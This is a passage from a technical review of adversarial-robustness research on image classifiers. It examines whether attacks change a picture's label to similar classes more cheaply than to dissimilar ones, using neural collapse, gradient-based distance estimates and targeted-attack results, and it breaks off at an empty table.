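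The paper's silhouette scores are less one-sided than its plot. These scores compare an image's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group, so 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no separation. The plain network scored 0.211 for single classes. If all classes were equally far apart, sorting them into superclasses of five would reduce the score to about a fifth of that, 0.04, because four fifths of each image's group would be as distant as everything else. The actual score was 0.083. For the two broadest groups, equal spacing would give about 0.004, and the actual score was 0.037. The network therefore places similar classes closer together, but only weakly. Its mistakes also show this grouping. It got the class wrong for 22.5% of test images and the superclass wrong for 14.0%, so about 38% of its errors stayed within the superclass, compared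 with the 4% expected by chance.

Test images also matter because attackers usually start from images outside the training set. Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training images, and Malashin and colleagues found none on validation images. Other studies disagree. According to *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023), Hui and colleagues concluded that collapse occurs only on the training set, whereas Galanti and colleagues found that it carries over to test images and even to new classes.

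### What survives a collapse

Even on training images, the small variation that remains within a cluster of representations can hold a lot of information. Yang and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five odd pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels, confirmed by the usual measures that its representation had collapsed into five clusters, and then examined the variation within each cluster.

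Each one contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. Yang and colleagues separated these with an algorithm that had no access to the original labels, then used the resulting ten clusters as labels to train a linear classifier on the unchanged representation. It classified more than 93% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten original labels. They had to tell the algorithm how many clusters to look for, and they matched the clusters to class names in whichever way scored best. The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 epochs.

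This shows that the representation depends on both the pictures and the labels, but airplanes and dogs are not very similar classes. Two further experiments address the question more directly. In the first, Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100. Bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed together, while buses, pickup trucks and trains lay apart from them. Crabs and lobsters also stayed mixed. When the superclasses were random groups of classes, the network separated their members much better. The network thus placed classes with the same label closer together when they looked more alike.

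The second experiment split every CIFAR-10 class at random into two halves and gave each half its own one-hot label. This is the extreme case of similar classes with unrelated labels. The representation first formed ten clusters, then moved towards twenty as the network memorised the arbitrary split. At the end of training, the two halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other classes, but less so than before, which shows that one-hot labels can push similar classes apart.

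Yang and colleagues warn that the effect isn't universal. In the merged-label experiment, they saw it in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, an older design, and its strength depended on the training settings.

Complete collapse also requires enough feature dimensions. Placing $C$ points at equal distances takes at least $C - 1$ dimensions, so a standard ResNet-18, which has 512 features, can't do this for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), a study of language models, lists clean labels and training past zero error among the conditions for collapse.

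When there are too many classes for the number of features, some pairs have to be closer than others, and training determines which. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, studied this with weights and features of fixed length. In theory, the weight vectors should spread out so that the smallest distance between any one of them and the region spanned by the rest is as large as possible. A ResNet-18 with only ten features came close to this on CIFAR-100. The theory doesn't determine which class gets which vector, but Jiang and colleagues found that cat and dog often got closer weights than cat and truck, and that forcing a different assignment made the model worse. Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, also find that collapse still occurs beyond the limit, but into other geometric figures.

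Label smoothing works in the opposite direction by encouraging equal distances between classes, even when some look more alike than others. Müller and colleagues projected the representations of three ImageNet classes onto a plane. With one-hot labels, the images formed a continuous spread between poodles and tench (a fish). They write that smoothed labels "virtually erased" the information in this spread. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes how much is lost. It finds that the relations between classes survive when the predicted probabilities are averaged over all images of a class.

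Both findings can be right. Smoothing may remove the information that one particular poodle looks unusually fishlike, yet still leave poodles as a whole closer to other dogs than to fish. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) similarly describes the loss as a compression of information within classes. Smoothing also seems to weaken the grouping between classes, since *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) reports that the centres of similar ImageNet classes move further apart.

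### Class blocks in robust models

Robust models usually learn from the same one-hot labels as standard ones, yet Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, found that they group related classes more clearly. Their main method turns a trained network into a linear one:

1. Keep the trained weights, but remove the activation functions and batch normalisation, and replace max pooling with average pooling.
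2. Compute the gradient of each logit with respect to the pixels. Because the stripped network is linear, this gradient is the same for every image, and it gives each class $i$ a single picture-sized vector $W_i$.
3. Compute the cosine between the vectors of every pair of classes.

In robust CIFAR-10 models, the cosines were close to +1 between any two animals and between any two vehicles, and close to −1 between an animal and a vehicle. Standard models showed no such clear grouping. The pattern was similar on STL-10, another small dataset of animals and vehicles, and on selections from CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet.

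However, a cosine near +1 between cat and dog means that the linear version can hardly tell them apart. The full robust network can, since it classifies about 84% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Linearising has removed most of what the network uses to tell animals apart and left little more than a contrast between animals and vehicles. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the linear version has limited capacity, and they rely only on intuition to argue that its directions should still reflect those of the original.

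They did run two checks. First, they trained models that were linear from the start, so there was nothing to remove. The robust linear model again showed blocks, though it classified only 29% of unaltered images correctly. Second, they measured distances between class means in the full ResNet-18. The robust model again grouped animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles more clearly than the standard model did. The second check is more convincing because it leaves the network intact.

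The lack of blocks in linearised standard models need not contradict Filus and Żarski, who found blocks in the last-layer weights of a standard ResNet-18. A last-layer weight vector describes how a class uses the network's final features, whereas $W_i$ describes the path from pixels to logit with the activation functions removed. A standard network may well recognise fur in a way that depends on those functions.

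Another experiment by Bai and colleagues suggests that standard models do group related classes. They took four CIFAR-100 superclasses (fish, flowers, household electrical devices and people), trained models on four of the five classes in each, and tested them on the fifth. The standard ResNet-18 put 80.8% of the unfamiliar images in the right superclass, and a mildly robust one 82.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. When the four superclasses were all mammals, such as large carnivores and small mammals, accuracy was only 30.3% for the standard model and 28.0% for the robust one. Both models had learned broad differences in appearance but not the finer groups that a zoologist or dataset designer would draw.

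The blocks reappeared when Bai and colleagues attacked the models. They used PGD with twenty steps and a budget of 8/255, both untargeted and with each of the nine wrong classes as a target, and recorded how often an attack on class $i$ ended in class $j$. Success depended on the superclass, especially in robust models. Untargeted attacks on the robust model readily turned animals into other animals but almost never turned vehicles into animals. The targeted attacks are better evidence of how hard it is to turn one class into another, because an untargeted attack that turns a car into a truck doesn't test how hard it would be to turn the car into a horse.

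Bai and colleagues then tried to strengthen the grouping. They read the two superclasses off the linearised robust model and retrained from scratch with an extra penalty on differences between the outputs in each superclass:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{i \in \text{vehicles}} \|z_i - \bar z_{\text{vehicles}}\| + \sum_{j \in \text{animals}} \|z_j - \bar z_{\text{animals}}\|$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average output for the superclass. The following accuracies are percentages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without and with the penalty. AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's combination of several attacks, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the network:

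| Checkpoint | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 84.20 → 85.43 | 50.12 → 52.54 | 46.58 → 47.21 |
| Last | 84.27 → 85.53 | 46.50 → 47.78 | 41.90 → 43.21 |

Bai and colleagues emphasise a gain of 1.31 points against AutoAttack, but that is for the last checkpoint. The gain is 0.63 points for the best checkpoint, which is the better one to use. That checkpoint gained 2.42 points against PGD, so part of the apparent improvement probably comes from the penalty making PGD less effective. They repeated the PGD attack five times with similar results, but this shows only that the attack is consistent. A second training run might differ by as much as 0.63 points. The experiment therefore only slightly supports the idea that more similarity makes a model more robust.

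No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to test the linearised result directly. The closest recent work, *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), studies models that classify an image by matching it with text. It generated attacks against the superclass instead of the exact class and found that they still worked on three adversarially fine-tuned models. It did not examine how those models arrange their classes, but its result gives reason to doubt that adversarial training always secures the boundary between superclasses.

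## How the distance from an image to each wrong class is determined

The third step of the explanation is that if a network places all classes equally far apart in its representation, every wrong class must be equally far from the image in pixels. The premise is doubtful because ordinary networks place related classes closer together. The inference is also invalid, because a network can turn two equally small pixel changes into very different movements of the representation. Two classes can therefore be equally far away in the representation and still require pixel changes of very different sizes to reach.

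### A linear estimate of the cost

The simplest case is a classifier whose logits are linear in the pixels, $z_i = a_i \cdot x + b_i$. Let $y$ be the correct class and $j$ a wrong one. A change $\delta$ to the image reduces the gap $z_y - z_j$ by $(a_j - a_y)\cdot\delta$, and the two logits become equal when this reduction equals the original gap. For a change of a given length, the reduction is greatest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $a_j - a_y$, where it equals $\|a_j - a_y\|\,\|\delta\|$. The shortest change that closes the gap therefore has length $(z_y - z_j)/\|a_j - a_y\|$.

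A deep network isn't linear, but close to a given picture its logits change roughly as their gradients predict. Replacing each $a_i$ with the gradient of $z_i$ with respect to the pixels gives an estimate of the cost:

$$D_j(x) \approx \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_j\|_2}$$

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) describes the numerator as the distance an attack has to cover and the denominator as its speed.

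Suppose a cat picture has logits of 8 for cat, 5 for dog and 1 for truck. Suppose also that the norm in the denominator is 2 for dog and 8 for truck. Then

$$D_{\text{dog}} \approx \frac{8-5}{2} = 1.5, \qquad D_{\text{truck}} \approx \frac{8-1}{8} = 0.875$$

The classifier assigns dog about 55 times the probability it assigns truck, but a smaller change to the image is enough to switch the prediction from cat to truck than from cat to dog. This is because truck's logit gains on cat's four times as fast as dog's does.

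The estimate gives the distance at which class $j$ overtakes the correct class, but another wrong class may already be ahead of both by then. In this example, that can't happen with truck, because a change of length 0.875 closes the gap between cat and dog by at most 1.75, which leaves cat ahead of dog by at least 1.25. It could happen with dog, because a change of length 1.5 can close the gap between cat and truck by up to 12 if the directions toward dog and truck are similar. In a linear classifier, the estimate is therefore exact for the nearest wrong class and a lower bound for the others.

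*DeepFool* (2015) gives an early geometric version of this idea. The images that a linear classifier labels "cat" fill a region with flat faces, and the smallest change that alters the label moves an image straight to the closest face. The DeepFool attack applies this to a deep network by repeatedly approximating the network as linear and stepping towards the closest face.

Which wrong class is closest also depends on the norm. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses a version of the formula that works for several norms. For $L_\infty$ distance, the denominator becomes the $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values. Suppose the gradient difference for truck is nonzero at only one pixel value, so that its $L_1$ norm is also 8, while the one for dog consists of 100 values of 0.2 each. Its $L_2$ norm is still 2, but its $L_1$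 norm is 20. The distance to dog is now 3/20 = 0.15, while the distance to truck is still 0.875. The order reverses because an $L_\infty$ attack can change all 100 values as easily as one.

The scale of the logits can distort the results of an ordinary PGD attack, but it doesn't affect the distance given by the formula, because dividing every logit by 10 also divides every gradient by 10. Croce and Hein based their attack on the formula partly for this reason.

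### How far to trust the estimate

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, turned the estimate into a guaranteed minimum. Their bound replaces the gradient difference at the picture with the largest one anywhere within a distance $R$:

$$D_j(x) \ge \min\left(R,\; \frac{z_y - z_j}{\max_{\|x'-x\|\le R}\|\nabla z_y(x') - \nabla z_j(x')\|_2}\right)$$

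If the norm for truck is 8 at the cat picture and never exceeds 10 within a distance of 1, the distance from the picture to the truck class is at least 0.7. The maximum norm within a given distance is hard to find. Hein and Andriushchenko derived bounds on it for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, and they warn that the computation grows rapidly with more layers.

Many networks use ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) describes how these networks divide the space of possible pictures into tiles with flat sides. The logits are exactly linear within each tile, so the linear estimate is correct if the boundary with class $j$ lies in the same tile as the picture. However, each further layer divides the tiles more finely, so a change that reaches the boundary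 may cross many of them.

*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) gives an idea of the size of the resulting error. On CIFAR-10, the median change that DeepFool found had an $L_2$ length of 0.15. A correction that turns the change to meet the boundary at a right angle, as the shortest change must, reduced the median to 0.10. DeepFool also tends to overshoot, and many of its changes would still have worked at nine tenths of their length. Errors of this size could easily reverse the order of two classes with similar estimated distances.

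Melamed and colleagues found the linear approximation good enough to rank classes. Using robust models for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they moved from each test image towards the edge of the perturbation budget in 100 steps. The gradient barely changed in random directions. It changed more in the direction of an attack, where small deviations added up, but the logits still followed the linear prediction closely in the examples they plotted. They suspect that networks are less linear around images that are hard to attack.

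### Why the highest-scoring rival may not be the cheapest

An attacker who wants any wrong class often starts with the one that has the second-highest logit, because the model seems closest to choosing it. Similarly, AutoAttack, the standard test of robustness, aims its targeted attacks at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, since trying all 999 wrong classes of ImageNet would take too long. This approach considers the gap between the logits but ignores how quickly that gap closes as the image changes, which also affects how large a change the attack needs.

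The MALT attack saves time by estimating the image's distance to each of the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, then attacking only the nine closest. Melamed and colleagues show two ImageNet images that withstood all of AutoAttack but not MALT, which succeeded by targeting the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

On four robust CIFAR-100 models and five robust ImageNet models, MALT succeeded on every picture that AutoAttack did, and lowered the accuracy under attack by a further 0 to 0.07 percentage points. For the best ImageNet model, accuracy fell from 59.90% to 59.84%, which is three more misclassified pictures out of 5,000. The larger benefit was speed. MALT needs at most 1,900 passes through the network per picture, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack, and was about five times faster on ImageNet and 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100.

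The small gain in successes means that if an image is vulnerable within the budget, one of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits is usually within reach. It doesn't mean that the class with the highest logit is usually the nearest. On the ImageNet model that Melamed and colleagues examined more closely, successful attacks reached the top-ranked target much more often when the researchers ranked targets by estimated distance instead of by logit. The logits are still very informative, since estimating the distance to all 999 wrong classes, instead of only the 100 with the highest logits, left the accuracy under attack unchanged at 59.84%.

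In the formula, similarity between classes has two opposing effects on the distance. For a picture of a cat, dog usually has a higher logit than truck, which shortens the distance to dog. But if the network recognises cats and dogs partly by the same features, changing those features raises or lowers both logits together. The gradient difference is then small, which lengthens the distance to dog.

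This second effect can be large. Suppose the pixel vectors have length 1, with a cosine of 0.9 between cat and dog and −0.9 between cat and truck, much as in the linearised robust models of Bai and colleagues. The norm of the difference is then $\sqrt{2 - 1.8} = 0.45$ between cat and dog and $\sqrt{2 + 1.8} = 1.95$ between cat and truck. Truck is therefore farther from the image than dog only if its logit trails cat's by more than four times as much as dog's does. Untargeted attacks on the full robust model nevertheless almost never turned vehicles into animals, so the difference in logits presumably outweighs the difference in gradients there, although the formula doesn't guarantee this.

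### Equal spacing without equal costs

The best case for the third step is a network that has undergone complete neural collapse. With ten classes and centred class means of length 1, any two means are 1.49 apart, and the boundary between two classes runs halfway between their means. In the representation, a collapsed cat picture is therefore 0.745 from its boundary with each of the nine wrong classes, so dog is no closer than truck.

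An attacker changes pixels, however, and can only move the representation through the network. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the representation $h(x)$ with respect to the pixels. Since $z_i = w_i \cdot h(x) + b_i$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla z_y - \nabla z_j = J^\top (w_y - w_j)$$

Collapse makes the logit gap $z_y - z_j$ and the length of $w_y - w_j$ the same for every wrong class. But $J^\top$ can lengthen or shorten a vector depending on its direction, and collapse places no condition on $J$. If $s_j$ is the furthest that a pixel change of length 1 can move the representation towards the mean of class $j$, the estimated cost becomes

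$$D_j \approx \frac{0.745}{s_j}$$

Suppose that $s_j$ is 2 in the direction of dog and 0.5 in the direction of truck. Reaching dog then takes a pixel change of about 0.37, and reaching truck takes one of about 1.49, four times as large, even though both classes are equally far away in the representation. If the two values of $s_j$ were swapped, truck would need the smaller change. The third step would follow only if the network stretched pixel changes equally in all nine directions.

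There is some reason to expect more stretching between classes that look alike, but the argument is weak. Suppose a cat picture is 5 away from a dog picture and 10 away from a truck picture in pixel distance. A collapsed network still has to place all three 1.49 apart, so on average it has to stretch the line from cat to dog twice as much as the line from cat to truck. However, Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor measure of how alike two pictures look, and the stretching may happen anywhere along the line. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that an ideal robust classifier would be roughly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. Such a network would do nearly all its stretching far from any real picture, where a small attack could not reach.

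### From distances in the representation to distances in pixels

A limit on stretching makes it possible to say something about pixels after all. A network is $L$-Lipschitz around a picture $x$ if, for every other picture $x'$,

$$\|h(x) - h(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

so that no pixel change moves the representation more than $L$ times as far. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, prove that if every point within a distance $r$ of $h(x)$ has the same predicted class, then so does every picture within $r/L$ of $x$. The proof takes one line, because a pixel change no longer than $r/L$ moves the representation by at most $r$. They call the theorem "somewhat trivial", but it is the missing link between the two kinds of distance.

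For the collapsed cat picture, $r$ is 0.745. If $L$ is 2, every wrong class is at least 0.37 away. This minimum is the same for dog and truck, but their actual distances can be larger. Truck can be 1.49 away without violating the condition, because the network may stretch distances in that direction by less than $L$ allows. The theorem can therefore show that a picture is safe, but not that all wrong classes are equally far away.

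Khan and colleagues apply it to prototype classifiers, which assign a picture to the class of the nearest stored example in the representation. This is close to what a collapsed network does with its class means. For these classifiers, a safe radius is easy to calculate:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|h(x) - h(w^-)\| - \|h(x) - h(w^+)\|\right)$$

Here $w^+$ is the prototype of the correct class nearest to the image, and $w^-$ is the nearest prototype of any wrong class. If the image lies exactly at $w^+$ and $w^-$ is 1.49 away, the formula again gives 0.745.

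To limit the stretching, they added random noise to each training picture and penalised the network whenever the representation moved more than 0.032 times as far as the pixels. A smaller $L$ doesn't help if $r$ shrinks by the same factor. Dividing every representation by 10, for example, would reduce both tenfold and leave $r/L$ unchanged. The penalty has to reduce the stretching around each picture while the classes stay apart.

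It partly achieved this on MNIST. For the prototype classifier, the average $L_2$ change that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed rose from 1.57 to 2.93. Under PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.20, the classifier kept about 53% accuracy, while all the models trained without the penalty fell to nearly zero. On CIFAR-10, however, the average change needed for the Carlini–Wagner attack was 0.194 with and without the penalty, and accuracy on unaltered images dropped from 79.2% to 76.5%.

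The measured stretching helps explain the difference. It averaged 0.028 on MNIST, just below the target limit, but 0.081 on CIFAR-10, where 95% of the sampled pairs exceeded it. These averages understate the problem because they come from random noise, whereas an attack searches for the direction of greatest stretching. Khan and colleagues therefore describe the robustness they found as empirical, not guaranteed.

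### Attacks on collapsed networks

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, directly tested what attacks do to equally spaced classes. They trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG network on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, long enough for neural collapse on the training images, and repeated each run three times. They then attacked the training images, because collapse did not extend to the test set, using ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255.

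Random noise of a similar size hardly disturbed the arrangement, but the attacks destroyed it. When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked pictures by their correct class, the groups were no longer tight or equally spaced. When they grouped the pictures by the class the network now gave them, the mean of each group pointed in almost the same direction as the original mean of that class. For comparison, the means of two different classes were 96 degrees apart. An attacked cat picture that the network labelled "dog" had thus moved most of the way to where real dog pictures lay. Su and colleagues call this cluster leaping. It is a little surprising, because an untargeted attack only pushes the picture away from its correct class and could have left it somewhere between the others.

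The leaps took many more of the attacked pictures to some classes than to others, and with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 a class might receive none at all. This is hard to reconcile with every wrong class being equally far from an image. If the representation is symmetric, the natural explanation is that the network stretches pixel changes more in some directions than in others. Two other causes may contribute. Collapse is never quite complete, so small differences between the wrong logits could steer the attack, and PGD does not necessarily stop at the nearest boundary. The counts also combine pictures from all original classes, so they don't show whether pictures of cats in particular tended to be classified as dogs.

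To remove the imbalance, Su and colleagues ran targeted attacks from each class $i$ to class $i+1$, and from the last class back to the first. Every attack succeeded. The attacked pictures again ended up close in direction to the target's class mean. The averages for the ten targets were almost equally far apart in angle, but they differed in length, and the attacked pictures were more scattered around their averages than ordinary pictures. The results were similar on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a selection of ten ImageNet classes.

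In the usual numbering of CIFAR-10, this circle stays among animals or among vehicles in eight of its ten steps. The exceptions are automobile to bird and horse to ship, and on a standard model these attacks also succeeded every time. A success rate of 100% shows only that the target class was within the allowed distance in every case. If bird were four times as far as truck from a picture of an automobile, and both distances were below 8/255, the success rate would still be 100%.

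The size of the changes is more informative. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared the smallest changes their attacks needed with and without a chosen target, at resolutions from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels. Attacks with a chosen target needed only modestly larger changes, and the difference shrank as the resolution increased. This is perhaps the best support for the third step, at least as a rough approximation, since it suggests that reaching an average wrong class takes only a slightly larger change than reaching the nearest one.

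The finding by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues has limited relevance to cats and trucks for two reasons. First, as they point out, a modest average difference can hide a few pairs of classes that require very large perturbations. Second, their datasets contain few dissimilar classes. One covers 15 kinds of vegetable seeds, so every wrong class is another seed. Another covers 30 dishes, and the third labels pictures by which of ten image generators produced them.

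They also offer a theoretical reason for the small difference. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that isn't extremely small, so a chosen class should be nearly as close as any other. This argument assumes that pictures are spread fairly evenly through the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the volume their image classes occupy and found that it is tiny and shrinks fast as resolution increases, so the theory's assumptions don't hold for real pictures. They leave open whether geometry or network design causes the trend.

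### Whether equal spacing helps or harms robustness

Su and colleagues next made the same networks robust by training them on attacked pictures until they classified every training picture correctly, with and without an attack. Equal spacing appeared again. The class means of the attacked training pictures coincided with those of the unaltered ones, although the attacked pictures were more scattered around them. In these networks, attacking a training picture no longer makes it leap to another class.

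Networks trained with TRADES, another method of robust training, also fitted the training data but did not collapse. TRADES applies the usual loss to unaltered pictures and adds a penalty for any difference between the outputs for a picture and its attacked version. The scatter within classes was about ten times as large as with ordinary adversarial training, and the class means never became equally spaced. Su and colleagues conclude that collapse is "not necessary for robust classification".

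Collapse isn't sufficient for robustness either, since the standard networks collapsed and still failed under every attack. Papyan and colleagues found that networks become more robust as they collapse. This is consistent with the failures, because the smallest change that fools a network can grow during training and still remain well below 8/255.

These experiments compare whole training methods, so they don't isolate the effect of spacing. They also mainly concern training pictures. On test pictures, the robust networks were even further from collapse than the standard ones and classified fewer than 40% correctly under attack.

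Another of their findings suggests that the vulnerability of standard networks lies in how they process a change. Su and colleagues built simple classifiers from the class means in the early layers of a standard network. These classifiers correctly labelled about 40% of the attacked pictures, although the full network got all of them wrong. The attacked pictures still looked much like ordinary ones in the early layers and moved to another class only later on. (The attacks targeted the full network. An attack aimed at an early layer would probably do more damage.)

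Designers of defences disagree about how to space the classes. *3D-ANC* (2025), a defence for classifiers that recognise objects from sets of 3D points, pushes the class centres to equal angles to improve robustness. *CCAR* (2026) instead trains the representation into separate blocks. It argues that equal spacing mixes information across all dimensions, whereas blocks leave regions of almost no activity that can absorb an attack.

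The distance formula partly supports both sides. For class means of a fixed length, equal spacing makes the smallest distance between any two as large as possible, so moving cat and dog closer together reduces the margin between them. This favours equal spacing if the network stretches pixel changes equally in all directions. If it stretches them more between cat and dog than between cat and truck, as in the example where the image's distance was 0.37 to dog and 1.49 to truck, moving dog further from cat would increase the image's distance to the nearest wrong class, even if truck moved closer. A label that encodes similarity would encourage the opposite. The argument for *CCAR* concerns how far an attack can move the representation, which the spacing of the class means does not determine.

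## Whether unlike classes are harder to reach on purpose

The most direct test of the third step is to aim targeted attacks at similar and dissimilar classes and compare the results. Dissimilar classes are usually harder to reach. It is difficult to say how much harder, because some experiments report only success rates, and attacks with similar success rates can require very different amounts of effort.

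### Similar and dissimilar targets on ImageNet

In *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, Filus and Cruz-Duarte attacked three standard ImageNet networks: EfficientNetV2-B0, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2. For each class, they chose the most similar and the least similar of the other 999 classes as targets in advance.

They did this with four measures of similarity. The Wu–Palmer measure finds the closest common ancestor of two words in WordNet and compares its depth in the hierarchy with the depths of the two words. For the other three, they used a language model to turn the class names into vectors and took the cosine between them. The models were BERT and TinyLLAMA, which learned from text alone, and CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions.

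They ran five attacks. Besides CW and PGD, these were FGSM, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient; MIM, which resembles PGD but carries over some of the direction of earlier steps; and SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs. On EfficientNetV2-B0, the attacks reached the chosen target for these shares of the pictures:

| Attack | WordNet, most similar | WordNet, least similar | CLIP, most similar | CLIP, least similar |
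|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 30% | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| FGSM | 27% | 2% | 27% | 1% |
| SPSA | 22% | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| MIM | 100% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

CW, FGSM and SPSA hit similar targets at least seven times as often as dissimilar ones. Similarity made no difference with PGD. The results were much the same on the other two networks, although the gap for CW was smaller on MobileNetV2, where the attack hit 46% of the similar WordNet targets and 24% of the dissimilar ones.

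CW's low success rate is odd because CW has no fixed limit on how much it can change a picture. PGD reached the same classes from the same pictures, so suitable changes existed and CW must have stopped searching before it found them. FGSM changed the label of about 90% of the pictures, but mostly to a class other than the target. A low success rate can therefore mean that the target class is far away, or just that the attack is bad at finding it.

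### How a budget can hide a difference in cost

Treating the budget as a threshold would explain the split between the attacks. Suppose that making a classifier label some cat picture "dog" takes a perturbation of size 1, and making it say "truck" takes one of size 2. An attack with a budget of 1.5 can reach dog but not truck. A budget of 3 is enough for both and a budget of 0.5 is enough for neither, so the attack shows a difference between the two classes only when its budget is between 1 and 2.

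The same holds for averages over many pictures. For a perfect attack, the success rate at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of pictures whose cost lies within the budget:

$$S_t(\varepsilon) = \Pr\left(D_t(x) \le \varepsilon\right)$$

The average cost depends on the success rate at every budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_t\right] = \int_0^\infty \left(1 - S_t(\varepsilon)\right) d\varepsilon$$

Suppose the smallest perturbation that makes a classifier label an image "dog" is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 across images, and the smallest that makes it choose "truck" is spread evenly between 1 and 3. Truck is then twice as far away on average. With a perturbation budget of 1.5, an attack could reach dog for 100% of images and truck for 25%. With a budget of 3, it could reach both for every image. PGD could therefore achieve its perfect score on dissimilar targets even if they were two or even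 ten times as far away as similar ones, if the budget was large enough.

Filus and Cruz-Duarte do not state the budgets or the number of steps, so this explanation of their results is an inference. It fits CW less directly, because the limit there was presumably on the length of the search rather than the size of the change. But a search that stops early is also more likely to reach a nearby class than a distant one.

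An older experiment shows the same effect more clearly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) compared three targets for each ImageNet picture: the wrong class that the network considered most likely, a random class and the class it considered least likely. One of its attacks, an iterative variant of FGSM, tried budgets from a fixed list and kept the smallest that worked. On MobileNet, the average $L_\infty$ change was 0.010 for all three targets, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. But 0.01 was the smallest budget on the list, so this result is weak evidence that the targets were equally hard to reach. The CW attack, which had no such list, needed average $L_2$ changes of 0.190 for the most likely wrong class, 0.603 for the random class and 0.837 for the least likely class on the same network.

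Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a threshold called the "forbidden distance". They say an attack can turn one class into another only if the distance between the two classes is no greater than this threshold. One of their distance measures counts the steps from a picture to its nearest neighbours, then to theirs, and so on until the other class appears. But they average this count over all pictures of a class, and a rule with one distance for each pair of classes predicts that an attack either always works or never does. CW's 30% shows why the distance has to vary from picture to picture.

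### The smallest change for each target

Carlini and Wagner had already measured costs directly when they introduced the CW attack. They attacked 1,000 pictures from each dataset and reported the average change needed for the easiest wrong class, for a random one and for the hardest. (On ImageNet, they approximated the two extremes with 100 randomly chosen targets.) Every attack succeeded, so these figures do not suffer from the threshold problem:

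| Dataset and norm | Easiest class | Random class | Hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $L_2$ | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet, $L_2$ | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

In $L_2$, the hardest class needed three times as large a change as the easiest on CIFAR-10 and about seven times as large on ImageNet. This is hard to reconcile with the third step. Measurement noise seems too small to explain a factor of three, though it would create some gap between the smallest and largest measurements even if every class needed an equally large change. When Carlini and Wagner checked how their way of choosing the constant $c$ affected the result, they found that 98% of the changes were within 30% of the best they could get with any $c$.

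The $L_\infty$ figures for CIFAR-10 also help to explain why the targeted attacks on collapsed networks by Su and colleagues always succeeded. Those attacks used the usual budget of 8/255, and on this standard network even the hardest class takes an average change of only 0.019, or about 5/255. For a robust model, 8/255 is a tight budget, which may be why Bai and colleagues saw clearer class blocks when they attacked robust models than when they attacked standard ones.

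The figures cannot show that the hardest class is an unlike one, because Carlini and Wagner identified the easiest and hardest classes by attacking them, and these may differ from one image to the next regardless of similarity. They do mention that turning a handwritten 7 into a 6 was perhaps the hardest case in both $L_0$ and $L_\infty$, and one of the few in $L_2$ where the change was visible. A 7 and a 6 look rather different, but this remark is about a single image of a 7.

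### Costs by the network's own ranking

The 2018 experiment chose its targets before the attack, which makes it more informative. It also estimated a minimum for each cost, so that the true value should lie between this minimum and the size of the change that CW found. The minimum comes from the bound by Hein and Andriushchenko, which requires the steepest rate at which the logit gap can close near the picture. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* estimates that rate in four steps:

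1. Pick 1,024 random points near the picture and calculate the norm of the gradient difference at each.
2. Keep the largest value.
3. Repeat this 500 times.
4. Fit the 500 values to a type of distribution that describes maxima and has an upper limit, and use that limit as the steepest rate.

The following ranges run from the average estimated minimum to the average $L_2$ change that CW found, for 100 ImageNet pictures:

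| Network | Most likely wrong class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
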